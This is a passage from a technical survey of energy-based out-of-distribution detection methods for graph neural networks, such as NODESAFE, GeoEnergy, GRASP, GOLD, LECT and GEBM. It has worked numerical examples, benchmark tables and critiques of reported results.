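The large gain on Cora held up, but the one on Citeseer shrank by more than half. On Pubmed, NODESAFE was 12 points worse than GNNSafe. On Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, which the 2024 paper did not include, the two methods were within half a point of each other, because GNNSafe already had an FPR95 below 5%. Wang, Qiu and Huang had less reason to tune NODESAFE carefully than its developers did, so their figures may understate its performance. Still, the difference on Pubmed is large enough to suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the training settings.

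Yang and colleagues list AUROCs of 87.52% for GNNSafe and 90.62% for GNNSafe++ on Pubmed's structure shift. These are identical to the AUROCs they list for Cora, so they probably copied them by mistake. They also took the results for competing methods from the GNNSafe paper and gave no standard deviations for their own results.

### Separating the norm from the direction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, look for the problem in the way the last layer computes the logits. Apart from the constant term, the logit for class $i$ depends on the lengths of the class's weight vector $w_i$ and the node's feature vector $h$, and on the angle $\theta_i$ between them:

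$$f_i = w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

A logit can therefore be large because the node's feature vector points in the direction of a class or because the vector is long, and the energy combines both effects.

Suppose there are two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ID node with features (5, 0) points exactly in the direction of the first class. Its logits are 5 and 0, and its energy is −5.0. An OOD node with features (12, 12) points midway between the classes, but its logits are 12 and 12 and its energy is −12.7, so the detector scores it as much more familiar. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that high-norm OOD nodes are systematically misclassified in this way. They also observe that GNNs tend to give nodes of the same class feature vectors with similar directions, which they call angular clustering. Direction should therefore help indicate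 whether a node belongs to a known class.

Their method, GeoEnergy, divides each class's weight vector by its length and leaves the feature vectors unchanged. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), this separates the contributions of direction and magnitude before the detector computes the energy. GeoEnergy doesn't require retraining, so it can be added to an existing energy-based detector. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that it consistently improves detection and the reliability of the classifier's confidence across several benchmarks and kinds of shift. Wang, Qiu and Huang did not include GeoEnergy among their baselines.

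Normalising the weights helps when some classes have longer weight vectors than others. Suppose the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 1). An OOD node with features (3, 3) has logits of 9 and 3 and an energy of −9.0, while an ID node of the second class with features (0, 5) has an energy of −5.0. After normalisation, the OOD node's logits are both 3 and its energy is −3.7. The ID node's energy is still −5.0, so it is now lower than the OOD node's, as it should be.

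Normalisation can also change the predicted class. With the same weights, a node with features (1, 2) has logits of 3 and 2 before normalisation and 1 and 2 after. To keep the classifier's original predictions, a user would have to take the labels from the original weights and the energy from the normalised ones.

But the length of the feature vector still multiplies every logit. In the example with features (12, 12), the weight vectors already have length 1, so normalising them changes nothing and the OOD node keeps its energy of −12.7. Dividing by the weight lengths removes differences between classes, but the high-norm nodes are misclassified because of differences between nodes. The method may still help if those nodes mostly lean towards classes with long weight vectors.

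### Which part of the logits to control

Both methods keep the energy formula, but they handle magnitude in opposite ways. NODESAFE treats differences in logit length between nodes as noise and trains the network to reduce them. GeoEnergy keeps each node's feature length as part of the score. This should help if in-distribution nodes usually have longer feature vectors than OOD nodes, and hurt if many OOD nodes have very long ones. NODESAFE's gains on Cora suggest that making logit lengths more equal helps more than it hurts there, but its results on Pubmed and the Russian Twitch network show that this isn't true everywhere.

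They also differ in how they treat logit shifts. The sum of a node's logits is the dot product of $h$ and the sum of the weight vectors, so it can be nonzero even when each weight vector is normalised. In the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logits of the OOD node sum to 24 and those of the ID node to 5. After subtracting each node's average logit, the OOD node has logits of 0 and 0 and an energy of −0.7, while the ID node has logits of 2.5 and −2.5 and an energy of −2.5. The ID node now has the lower energy, as it should, whereas normalising the weights left the two nodes in the wrong order. In this example, the long feature vector did harm only by shifting the logits, which NODESAFE's sum penalty controls.

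No such correction would detect an OOD node with features (12, 0), which point exactly in the direction of the first class. Its centred logits are 6 and −6, and its energy of −6.0 is still lower than the ID node's. Rescaling every node's logits to a common length would give the two nodes the same energy, so the energy score still couldn't separate them. A detector would need information that the direction of the features doesn't contain, such as the typical length of ID feature vectors.

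Neither method changes the averaging step, through which an extreme node affects its neighbours. Replacing the mean with a median would also limit this effect. In the earlier example, the median of the neighbours' energies −3, −3, −3 and −23 is −3, so the node would keep its energy and the detector would still reject it. The survey by Cai and colleagues describes a similar method, RAGNOR, which compares the length of each node's feature vector with a reference based on the medians in its neighbourhood.

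## When averaging energies over neighbours helps (2024 to 2026)

NODESAFE and GeoEnergy change the energies that enter the averaging step. Whether the averaging then helps depends on which nodes the edges connect. Take the five nodes a to e from the earlier example, with the same starting energies, but replace the edges with a–d, a–e, b–d and c–e. Every edge now joins an ID node to an OOD node. One step of GNNSafe's rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives:

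| Node | Type | Neighbours | Starting energy | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ID | d, e | −8 | −5.75 |
| b | ID | d | −7 | −4.50 |
| c | ID | e | −3 | −4.00 |
| d | OOD | a, b | −2 | −4.75 |
| e | OOD | a, c | −5 | −5.25 |

Before the step, five of the six ID–OOD node pairs are in the right order. After it, only two are, both involving node a, so the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.33. The average ID energy rises from −6 to −4.75 and the average OOD energy falls from −3.5 to −5, so the ID nodes now have the higher average energy.

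### The condition on the edges

Let $p$ be the share of ID nodes' neighbours that are ID, and $q$ the share of OOD nodes' neighbours that are OOD. Write $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ for the average energies of the two groups, and suppose that neighbours have energies typical of their group. One step changes the averages to

$$\mu'_{\text{in}} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-\alpha)\big(p\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{out}}\big)$$

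$$\mu'_{\text{out}} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\big(q\,\mu_{\text{out}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{in}}\big)$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the new gap:

$$\mu'_{\text{out}} - \mu'_{\text{in}} = \big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)(p+q-1)\big]\,(\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor in brackets is $(p+q)/2$. In the rewired graph $p$ and $q$ are both zero, so the formula predicts a gap of zero. The actual gap is −0.25, because five nodes are too few for every neighbour to be typical.

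The shares $p$ and $q$ follow from the numbers of edges. Let $s_I$, $s_O$ and $s_M$ be the fractions of edges that are ID–ID, OOD–OOD and mixed. An ID–ID edge gives an ID neighbour to the node at each end, while a mixed edge gives one ID node an OOD neighbour, so

$$p = \frac{2s_I}{2s_I + s_M}, \qquad q = \frac{2s_O}{2s_O + s_M}$$

The neighbours of ID nodes have a lower average energy than the neighbours of OOD nodes only if $p + q > 1$, which works out to

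$$s_M^2 < 4\,s_I\,s_O$$

When ID–ID and OOD–OOD edges are equally common, this means that fewer than half of all edges may be mixed. The limit is much stricter when OOD nodes are rare, so the overall share of same-group edges can be misleading. For example, if 80% of edges are ID–ID, 1% are OOD–OOD and 19% are mixed, then 81% of edges stay within a group, but the condition fails because $0.19^2 = 0.036$ is more than $4 \cdot 0.80 \cdot 0.01 = 0.032$. The few OOD nodes link almost entirely to ID nodes, so their neighbours look as familiar as those of ID nodes.

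Having $p + q > 1$ is necessary for an improvement but not sufficient, because the averaging must also reduce the spread within each group by more than it reduces the gap between them. Return to the earlier calculation, with four neighbours per node and group averages one standard deviation apart. The AUROC starts at 0.76, and one step cuts the standard deviation to 56% of its starting value. The result depends on how many of the four neighbours belong to the node's own group:

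| Neighbours in own group | Gap that remains | AUROC after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

Averaging energies over neighbours helps when more than 56% of neighbours are in the same group as the node. This threshold is 71% for nodes with a single neighbour and approaches 50% for nodes with very many. It should be higher in a real graph, because message passing has already made neighbours' energies similar.

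The calculation also assumes that OOD nodes have a higher average energy than in-distribution nodes. If their average is lower, averaging over same-group neighbours reduces the noise but makes the ranking worse. In the example with four same-group neighbours, an AUROC of 0.24 would fall to 0.10.

Dropping the node's own energy ($\alpha = 0$) changes the factor to $p + q - 1$, which is −1 in the rewired graph. All six pairs are in the wrong order after one step and in the right order after two, because the neighbours of a node's neighbours are of its own kind. A graph where nearly every edge is mixed is as informative as one where nearly none is, provided we know which case applies. Neighbours are useless when $p + q$ is close to 1, because the factor is then close to 0.

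### The theorem of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues treat the edges as random. Two nodes of the same kind have an edge with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$, and an ID node and an OOD node have one with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. Their scores $g$ are higher for more familiar nodes, and they measure separation by $M(g)$, the average score of a set of ID test nodes minus the average score of an equally large set of OOD test nodes. If each set has $N_s$ nodes, $M(g)$ is positive and

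$$\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}} > \frac{1}{N_s}$$

then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and a constant $c$,

$$P\big(M(Ag) \ge M(g) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right)$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, so $Ag$ replaces each node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. Informally, averaging is very likely to help when same-group edges are far more probable than mixed ones, and is useless or harmful when the two are about equally probable or mixed edges are more so.

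The threshold $1/N_s$ comes from the sum. An ID node has on average $N_s\eta_{\text{intra}}$ ID neighbours and $N_s\eta_{\text{inter}}$ OOD neighbours in the two sets, and an OOD node has the reverse, so summing multiplies the expected separation by $N_s(\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}})$. With 1,000 nodes in each set and probabilities of 0.004 and 0.002, an ID node has about four ID and two OOD neighbours, and the separation doubles. A detector that averages then divides by the six neighbours, which leaves a third of the original separation. The growth in the theorem is a change of scale, which does not affect AUROC.

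The theorem also covers only the averages of the two groups, not the spread within them. It limits how far the separation can fall but does not guarantee that it rises. Its probability is informative only if $c$ is large compared with $\lVert g \rVert^2$, which is about 4,900 for 10,000 nodes with scores around 0.7. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect, but experiments have to measure its size.

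### Adding edges between training nodes

If same-group edges help, a detector could add some. GRASP (graph-augmented score propagation), by Sun and colleagues, adds them only between training nodes, which are certain to be ID. It joins every pair of nodes in a chosen set $G$ of training nodes, then spreads the scores over the enlarged graph. Sun and colleagues prove that this increases the separation after two steps if $G$ has more edges to ID test nodes than to OOD test nodes.

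The reason is visible when the matrix product is written out. Let $E$ be the matrix of added edges, with weight $\delta$. For a test node $i$,

$$\big((A + \delta E)^2 g\big)_i = (A^2 g)_i + \delta \cdot (\text{number of } i\text{'s neighbours in } G) \cdot \sum_{j \in G} g_j$$

Each test node's score rises with every edge it has into $G$. If $G$ contains ten nodes with a confidence of 0.9 each, their scores sum to 9, so each edge adds $9\delta$. An ID node with three edges into $G$ gains $27\delta$ and an OOD node with one edge gains $9\delta$, whatever their own scores were.

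Choosing $G$ requires some idea of which test nodes are ID. GRASP takes the test nodes with the highest and the lowest softmax confidence, evidently the top and bottom 5%, as probable ID and OOD nodes, and ignores the uncertain middle. It then gives each training node the ratio

$$h(i) = \frac{\text{edges from } i \text{ to probable ID nodes}}{\text{edges from } i \text{ to probable OOD nodes} + 1}$$

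and puts the half with the highest ratios into $G$. The scores, softmax confidence by default, then spread for eight steps. On Snap-patents, the largest graph in the tests, half of the training nodes is about 175,000, and joining all of them would take some 15 billion edges. GRASP never stores these edges, because passing scores along them only requires adding up the scores in $G$ once per step.

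Sun and colleagues tested softmax confidence and energy with plain averaging and with GRASP. They trained five GCNs on each graph and treated some classes as OOD. Chameleon and Squirrel, both networks of Wikipedia pages, are standard heterophilic benchmarks. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Graph | Softmax confidence | Softmax, averaged | Softmax, GRASP | Energy | Energy, averaged | Energy, GRASP |
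|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.56 | 88.02 | 93.50 | 85.47 | 87.52 | 88.34 |
| Amazon-Photo | 89.34 | 95.32 | 96.68 | 90.28 | 96.27 | 96.35 |
| Coauthor-CS | 94.34 | 97.15 | 97.75 | 95.67 | 95.82 | 96.64 |
| Chameleon | 57.96 | 50.35 | 76.93 | 59.20 | 50.42 | 62.04 |
| Squirrel | 48.51 | 36.21 | 61.09 | 45.07 | 36.49 | 60.66 |

Sun and colleagues say in their abstract that averaging is effective in most scenarios. Averaging helped detection with both scores on the three homophilic graphs but hurt it with both on the two heterophilic ones, and it reduced detection on Chameleon, one of the heterophilic graphs, to the level of guessing.

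Averaging raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by a mean of 4.1 points over the three homophilic graphs, against 2.7 for energy, and the averaged softmax score beat averaged energy on Cora and Coauthor-CS. With GRASP, softmax led by more, at 85.2% against 80.8% over all five graphs. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples started far behind on Cora at 70.9% but reached 91.5% with GRASP. In these tests, energy's small advantage before averaging therefore disappeared afterwards. One possible reason is that softmax confidence cannot exceed 1, so a node with extreme logits cannot dominate its neighbours' average as it can with energy.

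Sun and colleagues also varied the choice of $G$. Across the five graphs, plain averaging of softmax confidence had a mean AUROC of 73.4%. Joining the half of the training nodes with the lowest ratios gave 77.8%, a random half 81.2% and the half with the highest ratios 85.2%. Joining a random half thus gives about two thirds of the largest gain, and choosing the nodes with the highest ratios gives the rest.

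### Large graphs

The same paper includes five graphs with between roughly 170,000 and more than two million nodes. Reddit2 and ogbn-products are homophilic, and the other three are heterophilic. The table again gives AUROCs:

| Score | Reddit2 | ogbn-products | ArXiv-year | Snap-patents | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 46.61 | 70.19 | 47.24 | 46.99 | 54.70 |
| Energy | 44.13 | 68.13 | 51.35 | 46.03 | 29.02 |
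| GNNSafe | 31.99 | 85.66 | 35.30 | 27.35 | 60.32 |
| GRASP | 98.50 | 93.79 | 81.24 | 72.13 | 77.97 |

On four of these graphs, the energy score of an ordinary GCN performs at or below chance. GNNSafe's averaging raised the AUROC by 17.5 points on ogbn-products but lowered it by 12 to 19 points on Reddit2, ArXiv-year and Snap-patents.

Class homophily does not reliably predict these results. Averaging hurt on Reddit2 even though the graph is homophilic, as one would expect if the energies start in the wrong order and averaging reinforces the error. Wiki is heterophilic, but averaging doubled the AUROC. The two-group model doesn't explain the Wiki result, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ the gap can shrink but not change sign.

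GRASP reached an AUROC of 98.5% on Reddit2, although the softmax scores it started from had an AUROC of 46.6%, which is worse than chance. The separation is very unlikely to come from those scores. It more likely comes from the bonus for links into $G$, in which case GRASP detects nodes that are poorly connected to the training set. GRASP would then share the weakness of GKDE, which scores nodes only by their distance to labelled ones.

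Performance on the heterophilic graphs is still poor. GRASP's FPR95 was 2.4% on Reddit2, but 58.5% on Wiki, 73.9% on ArXiv-year, 75.2% on Snap-patents and 85.6% on Squirrel. Sun and colleagues also measured how accurately each method detects OOD nodes that have mixed edges. On Snap-patents the accuracy was 5.8% with softmax confidence, 0.4% after plain averaging and 9.9% with GRASP, so even GRASP missed about 90% of these nodes. GPN and OODGAT, which both need special training, ran out of memory on every large graph except ArXiv-year.

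### Guessing which edges are mixed

Users of these methods can't check the condition $s_M^2 < 4\,s_I\,s_O$ directly, because it involves nodes whose group is unknown. The labelled part of the graph doesn't help, because all labelled nodes are ID. An edge between two of them is never mixed, so a high homophily ratio there gives no information about how the OOD nodes connect.

One response is to assume homophily, as Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp (2023) do in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning*. They spread the scores of existing detectors over the graph, which improved them on four of six datasets. A user could test the assumption by treating each known class in turn as unfamiliar and counting its edges to the others, though new classes may connect differently. A more direct test is to label both ends of a random sample of edges by hand. If about 30% of edges are mixed, a sample of 100 gives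 the share to within about 9 points.

Other methods try to identify the individual edges. Song and Wang, who showed that deleting mixed edges improves detection, built OODGAT, a network that learns to weight some neighbours more than others. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 53.6% on Cora and averaged 55.7% over the five small graphs, well below the 74.9% for plain softmax confidence. Researchers who rerun a competing method can understate its performance, but Sun and colleagues' rerun of GKDE on Cora reached 86.3%, close to the figure its developers reported.

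Two other variants in Sun and colleagues' comparison also did worse than no averaging. One adds edges directly among the test nodes that the classifier considers probably ID or OOD, and scored 65.9% on average. The other, GAug, trains a predictor that adds and removes edges, and scored 68.5% on average. Sun and colleagues attribute the first variant's poor result to confirmation bias. If the classifier mistakes an OOD node for ID, the new edges connect it to real ID nodes, and averaging makes the error worse. GRASP uses the same guesses only to choose among training nodes, so a wrong guess does less harm. For heterophilic graphs, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed the energy model itself.

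Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation*, weight the neighbours instead of changing the edges. Their network, EPGNN, scores each edge using the energies of the two nodes it joins. Neighbours that seem to come from the same distribution should receive a larger weight in the average than others.

Because the weights depend on the energies, wrong energies can produce wrong weights. In the original five-node graph, node c is an ID node with an energy of −3. Its neighbours are a at −8, b at −7 and the OOD node d at −2. A rule that favours neighbours with similar energies would give most of the weight to d, c's only OOD neighbour, whereas plain averaging had corrected c's energy.

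EPGNN adds a training penalty, the joint alignment loss, on the difference between each node's energy and the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, with both rescaled to the same mean and spread. Entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so this penalty discourages logit shifts, much as NODESAFE's sum penalty does.

On Cora, Citeseer and Coauthor-CS, EPGNN had AUROCs of 93.4%, 84.3% and 98.5%, against 92.9%, 82.6% and 97.9% for GNNSafe++. The training data included 4% to 10% of each graph's OOD nodes, and EPGNN stopped training when the sum of its AUROC and classification accuracy no longer improved, which also requires known OOD nodes. GNNSafe++ is therefore the right comparison, since it also trains on OOD data. No standard deviations were reported for EPGNN's lead of 0.4 to 1.7 points.

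The weighted averaging contributed little of this gain. The paper reports that the alignment loss raised AUROC by a relative 9.05% on average, and the averaging by a further 1.13%. These figures match the separate results for the three graphs only if the Citeseer figure before averaging is 83.19, not the printed 93.19, which would mean that averaging lowered AUROC there by nine points. With that correction, the alignment loss added 7.6 percentage points on average and the averaging 1.0. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not test heterophilic graphs, where distinguishing between neighbours should matter most.

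### Graphs with several types of node

Many graphs are *heterogeneous*, meaning that their nodes are of different types, which is different from being heterophilic. A bibliographic graph, for example, may contain authors, papers and conferences, with edges from authors to papers and from papers to conferences. If the task is to classify authors, only authors have energies. An author's direct neighbours are all papers, so they have no energies to average.

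*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averages energies along *meta-paths*, which are fixed sequences of node types. For example, the path author–paper–author connects people who have written a paper together. The method, OODHG, computes the weights by multiplying the row-normalised adjacency matrices along the path. For this path, each weight is the probability of reaching a given neighbour by picking one of the author's papers at random and then one of that paper's authors at random.

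Suppose author x has written one paper with y and another alone. The random choice ends at x with probability 3/4 and at y with probability 1/4. If x has energy −2 and y has energy −8, the neighbour average for x is −3.5, and averaging that equally with x's own energy gives −2.75. Because the paths can lead back to the starting node, OODHG puts more weight on a node's own energy than the weight written in the formula. It repeats this averaging for every chosen meta-path and takes the mean of the results.

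Each path has its own values of $p$ and $q$. Co-authors may nearly always work in the same field, while films that share a keyword may belong to different genres. Because OODHG weights all paths equally, an uninformative path dilutes the useful ones.

OODHG also trains with a squared hinge that penalises ID nodes whose averaged energy is above a margin. It uses no outliers, so no term in the loss keeps the energies of OOD nodes high. Yin and colleagues tested it on two bibliographic graphs, DBLP and ACM, and on a film graph, IMDB, holding out one class from each as OOD. All the scores below use the same type of network, designed for heterogeneous graphs. FPR95 here treats OOD as the positive class, so these FPR95 figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

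| Score | DBLP, AUROC | DBLP, FPR95 | ACM, AUROC | ACM, FPR95 | IMDB, AUROC | IMDB, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.53 | 31.42 | 78.26 | 69.49 | 58.73 | 92.89 |
| Energy | 95.47 | 16.20 | 89.22 | 47.70 | 59.55 | 92.71 |
| OODHG | 98.11 | 5.99 | 95.58 | 14.92 | 62.02 | 89.16 |

On ACM, energy beat softmax confidence by 11 points of AUROC, far more than on the ordinary graphs. OODHG improved on energy by 2.6, 6.4 and 2.5 points. These gains come from both the averaging and the extra training loss. In Yin and colleagues' ablation, each helped separately and the two worked best together.

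GNNSafe did worse than plain energy on all three graphs, scoring 87.5% on DBLP. This was due more to the network than to the averaging, since GNNSafe ran on a simplified graph with a single node type and lost much of the other nodes' information.

No method worked well on IMDB. Yin and colleagues suggest that sparse connections limited the averaging, and that reducing each film's multiple genre labels to one discarded information. IMDB has about four edges per node, compared with nine in DBLP and fifty in ACM, which fits the first explanation. But plain energy was already close to guessing on IMDB, and averaging can do little when the two groups' scores barely differ.

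### Too many averaging steps

On DBLP, detection improved over the first few steps and then declined, as Wu and colleagues had found on Cora. Over-smoothing, the usual explanation, can't fully account for the decline. It means that all energies approach the same value until the nodes can't be told apart, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every energy moved towards −4.8 in proportion.

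For example, in the original five-node graph, all five energies lie within 0.07 of −4.8 after 20 steps, but every ID node still has a lower energy than either OOD node. A fixed threshold chosen before averaging would fail, but one set on the averaged energies of ID nodes would separate the groups perfectly.

Averaging changes the ranking because some differences in energy fade more slowly than others. It evens out energies quickly within a tightly linked cluster, but slowly between clusters with few links to each other. After many steps, the ranking reflects whichever division of the graph has the weakest connections. In the five-node graph, that division happens to separate a, b and c from d and e.

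Averaging energies over neighbours does not always help. Suppose the ID papers belong to two fields that rarely cite each other, and the OOD papers mostly cite the second field. After many rounds of averaging, the second field and the OOD papers have nearly equal energies, while the first field's energies remain different. A detector that accepts 95% of the ID papers must then accept almost all of the OOD papers. If the ID and OOD nodes are in separate connected graphs, repeated averaging gives every node in a graph the same energy, so the detector separates the two graphs either completely or not at all.

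GNNSafe limits the problem by using only two averaging steps and keeping half of each node's own energy at each step. GRASP uses eight, but the edges it adds probably reduce the risk. The nodes in $G$ have so many links to one another that they keep nearly the same high score through all eight steps, and the other nodes' scores then depend on how closely they connect to $G$.

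## Training graph models to separate energies (2024 to 2026)

Averaging can only rearrange the energies that a classifier produces, and ordinary cross-entropy training does nothing to raise the energies of unfamiliar nodes. GNNSafe++ raises them by training on real outliers, which users often don't have. Several newer methods don't need real outliers: GOLD and LECT make artificial ones, while GEBM and DeGEM construct an energy function meant to define a proper density. TIDE keeps the classifier's energy but changes what the classifier learns from the graph.

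### GOLD: outliers from a generator

*GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) works on the representations inside the network. With a two-layer GCN, these are the 64 numbers that the first layer computes for each node. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the GNN stays fixed while a generator learns to turn random noise into vectors that look like the representations of ID nodes. In the other, the generator stays fixed while the GNN learns to classify the ID nodes and to give them low energy and the generated vectors high energy.

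At first the generated vectors closely copy the real ones, so no score can separate them unless the GNN moves the real representations. Suppose each representation is a single number and those of the ID nodes lie between 4 and 6. The generator learns to produce numbers in that range. The GNN then shifts the ID nodes to between 7 and 9, and the generated numbers, still between 4 and 6, become the outliers. The generator next learns to imitate the new range, which keeps the outliers from being so far from the ID nodes that they are too easy to detect.

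This helps with real OOD nodes only if they stay roughly where the ID nodes used to be as the GNN changes. The training does not enforce this, because the loss includes no real OOD nodes. It seems to happen on Twitch, where the energies of real OOD nodes and generated vectors largely overlap after training. Training would not push an OOD node towards high energy if the node moved along with the ID nodes or landed in a region the generator never covered.

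GOLD also passes each node's averaged energy $e$ through a small network, the detector, which has one output $a$ for "ID" and one output $b$ for "generated". The final score is the energy of these two outputs:

$$e' = -\log\big(e^{a} + e^{b}\big)$$

Training the detector as a two-class classifier is not enough to make this score useful. Outputs of (6, 0) for an ID node and (0, 6) for a generated vector classify both correctly but give them the same energy, −6.0. Wang, Qiu and colleagues therefore add a divergence loss that pushes $e'$ below $e$ for ID nodes and above it for generated vectors. They also use an energy loss with two margins. Removing the divergence loss lowered AUROC on Cora from 95.8% to 34.6%, and using the two-class loss alone gave 10.2% on Twitch.

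The margin loss printed in GOLD is probably not the one used in its experiments. The printed version maximises $\max(0, t_{\text{ID}} - e)^2$ for ID nodes, where $e$ is the node's energy. If the margin $t_{\text{ID}}$ is −5, a node with energy −2 is on the wrong side but gets no correction because its term is zero, while a node at −9 is pushed lower still. Liu and colleagues' loss corrects the first node and leaves the second alone, and GOLD's code builds on GNNSafe's, which uses that loss.

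Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested two generators, a variational autoencoder that learns to compress and reconstruct vectors and a diffusion model that learns to remove noise step by step. They used the same graphs, two-layer GCN and kinds of shift as the GNNSafe tests. The table gives AUROCs in percent. GNNSafe++ and NODESAFE++ train on real outliers.

| Graph | GNNSafe | NODESAFE | GNNSafe++ | NODESAFE++ | GOLD, autoencoder | GOLD, diffusion |
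|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 66.82 | 89.99 | 95.36 | 98.50 | 99.26 | 99.46 |
| Cora | 91.25 | 94.39 | 92.98 | 95.36 | 89.96 | 95.84 |
| Amazon-Photo | 98.49 | – | 98.99 | – | 98.68 | 98.81 |
| Coauthor-CS | 98.82 | – | 99.28 | – | 98.78 | 99.00 |
| Arxiv | 71.06 | 72.44 | 74.77 | 75.49 | 71.52 | 73.90 |

GOLD's large gain is on Twitch, where FPR95 fell to 1.78%. GOLD's introduction compares this with 33.57% for GNNSafe++, but NODESAFE++ had already reached 3.43%. On Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, GOLD gained at most 0.3 points over GNNSafe. Its classification accuracy also fell, from 70.4% to 68.5% on Twitch and from 53.4% to 50.6% on Arxiv.

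Alternating between the two steps is essential. When the generator learned to imitate the ID nodes only once, before the rest of the training, AUROC was 89.6% on Cora and 69.8% on Arxiv, lower than for GNNSafe, which uses no outliers. Replacing the generated vectors with real outliers gave 97.6% on Twitch, 95.6% on Cora and 78.9% on Arxiv. Generated outliers were about as good as real ones on Cora and slightly better on Twitch, but 5 points worse on Arxiv, where the real outliers come from the years just before the test papers. The generator is trained only on papers from before 2015, so it has no information about how the field later changed.

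The generator is not used at test time, so scoring takes about as long as with GNNSafe. Training on Arxiv took 245 seconds with the diffusion model and 81 with the autoencoder, compared with 85 for GNNSafe and 132 for GNNSafe++.

### LECT: outliers written by a language model

In many graphs, each node comes with a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the texts of artificial OOD nodes for such graphs. Its method, LECT, first adds empty nodes and links each one to randomly chosen ID nodes. Each empty node gets at most as many links as there are training classes.

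Following a four-step prompt, the language model then infers the general domain from the names of the training classes, chooses a category outside them, considers the labels of the ID nodes that the new node links to, and writes a matching text. Some of the chosen categories are close to the training classes and others are remote. If the classes were branches of machine learning, databases might be a close category and botany a remote one.

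A smaller pre-trained language model converts all the texts, real and artificial, into vectors for the GNN, and LECT computes the usual energies from the GNN's logits. Two losses then compare the energies of linked nodes. For an ID node $i$ linked to an artificial node $j$, the pair loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (E_j - E_i)\big)$$

which is zero once the artificial node's energy is higher by at least the margin $\gamma$. The triplet loss takes an ID node $c$ together with an ID neighbour $i$ and an artificial neighbour $j$:

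$$\max\big(0,\; |E_i - E_c| - (E_j - E_c)\big)$$

Suppose $c$ has an energy of −8, $i$ has −7, $j$ has −5 and $\gamma$ is 4. The energy of the artificial node $j$ is 3 above that of $c$, so the pair loss is 1. The triplet loss is zero because the energies of the two ID nodes, $c$ and $i$, differ by only 1.

Both losses depend only on energy differences, so the user doesn't have to choose separate energy limits for ID nodes and outliers. But the differences are local, while a detector applies one threshold to the whole graph. In one part of the graph an ID node might have an energy of −8 and its artificial neighbour −4, and elsewhere the energies might be −3 and 1. With $\gamma = 4$ the pair loss is zero in both places, yet the artificial node at −4 has lower energy than the ID node at −3, so the detector scores it as more likely to be ID. Ma and colleagues add a constraint on the gap between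 the two groups' average energies, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

LECT depends on the language model predicting which topics will appear, and on OOD nodes linking to ID nodes more or less at random. It therefore suits label shift, in which new classes appear, better than a change in the edges alone or a drift in vocabulary among papers on a known subject. On a well-known public benchmark, the language model's training data may include the dataset's full list of classes, which would let it generate text about the held-out classes, so LECT's results could be better there than on a private graph.

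Ma and colleagues report that LECT consistently beat the best earlier methods on six benchmark datasets while still classifying well. LECT uses text vectors as input, whereas in the GNNSafe tests Cora's features, for example, only describe which words a paper contains. A comparison isolates the effect of the new losses only if the competing detectors get the same text vectors. The extra computation comes before training, when the language model writes a text for every artificial node.

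### GEBM: a density from an existing classifier

*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) modifies the energy of an ordinary trained GNN so that it can define a density. The raw energy usually can't, because a ReLU network's logits keep growing in some directions, which makes the normalizing integral over all inputs infinite.

They estimate how likely it is that this problem does not occur. Far from the data, the network is linear in each of its $L'$ unbounded regions. If each of the $C$ logits is equally likely to rise or fall there, and the integral is finite only when all of them fall, its chance of being finite is

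$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{C \cdot L'}$$

With seven classes, this is 1/128 for one unbounded region and about $10^{-21}$ for ten. The calculation treats the regions as independent, which they are not in a continuous network, but the conclusion hardly depends on this because a single badly behaved region is enough.

The repair adds a penalty to each class's energy. For every class $y$, GEBM fits a Gaussian to the network's outputs on that class's training nodes and uses

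$$\hat{E}(x, y) = -f_y(x) - \gamma \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(x)_y \mid \mu_y, \Sigma_y\big)$$

The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the typical output, so it eventually outweighs the logit, which grows only linearly. If a class's training nodes have a mean logit of 8 with variance 4, and $\gamma = 1$, a node with a logit of 8 gets an energy of −6.4 for this class. A node with a logit of 30 has an energy of −30 without the penalty and 32.1 with it.

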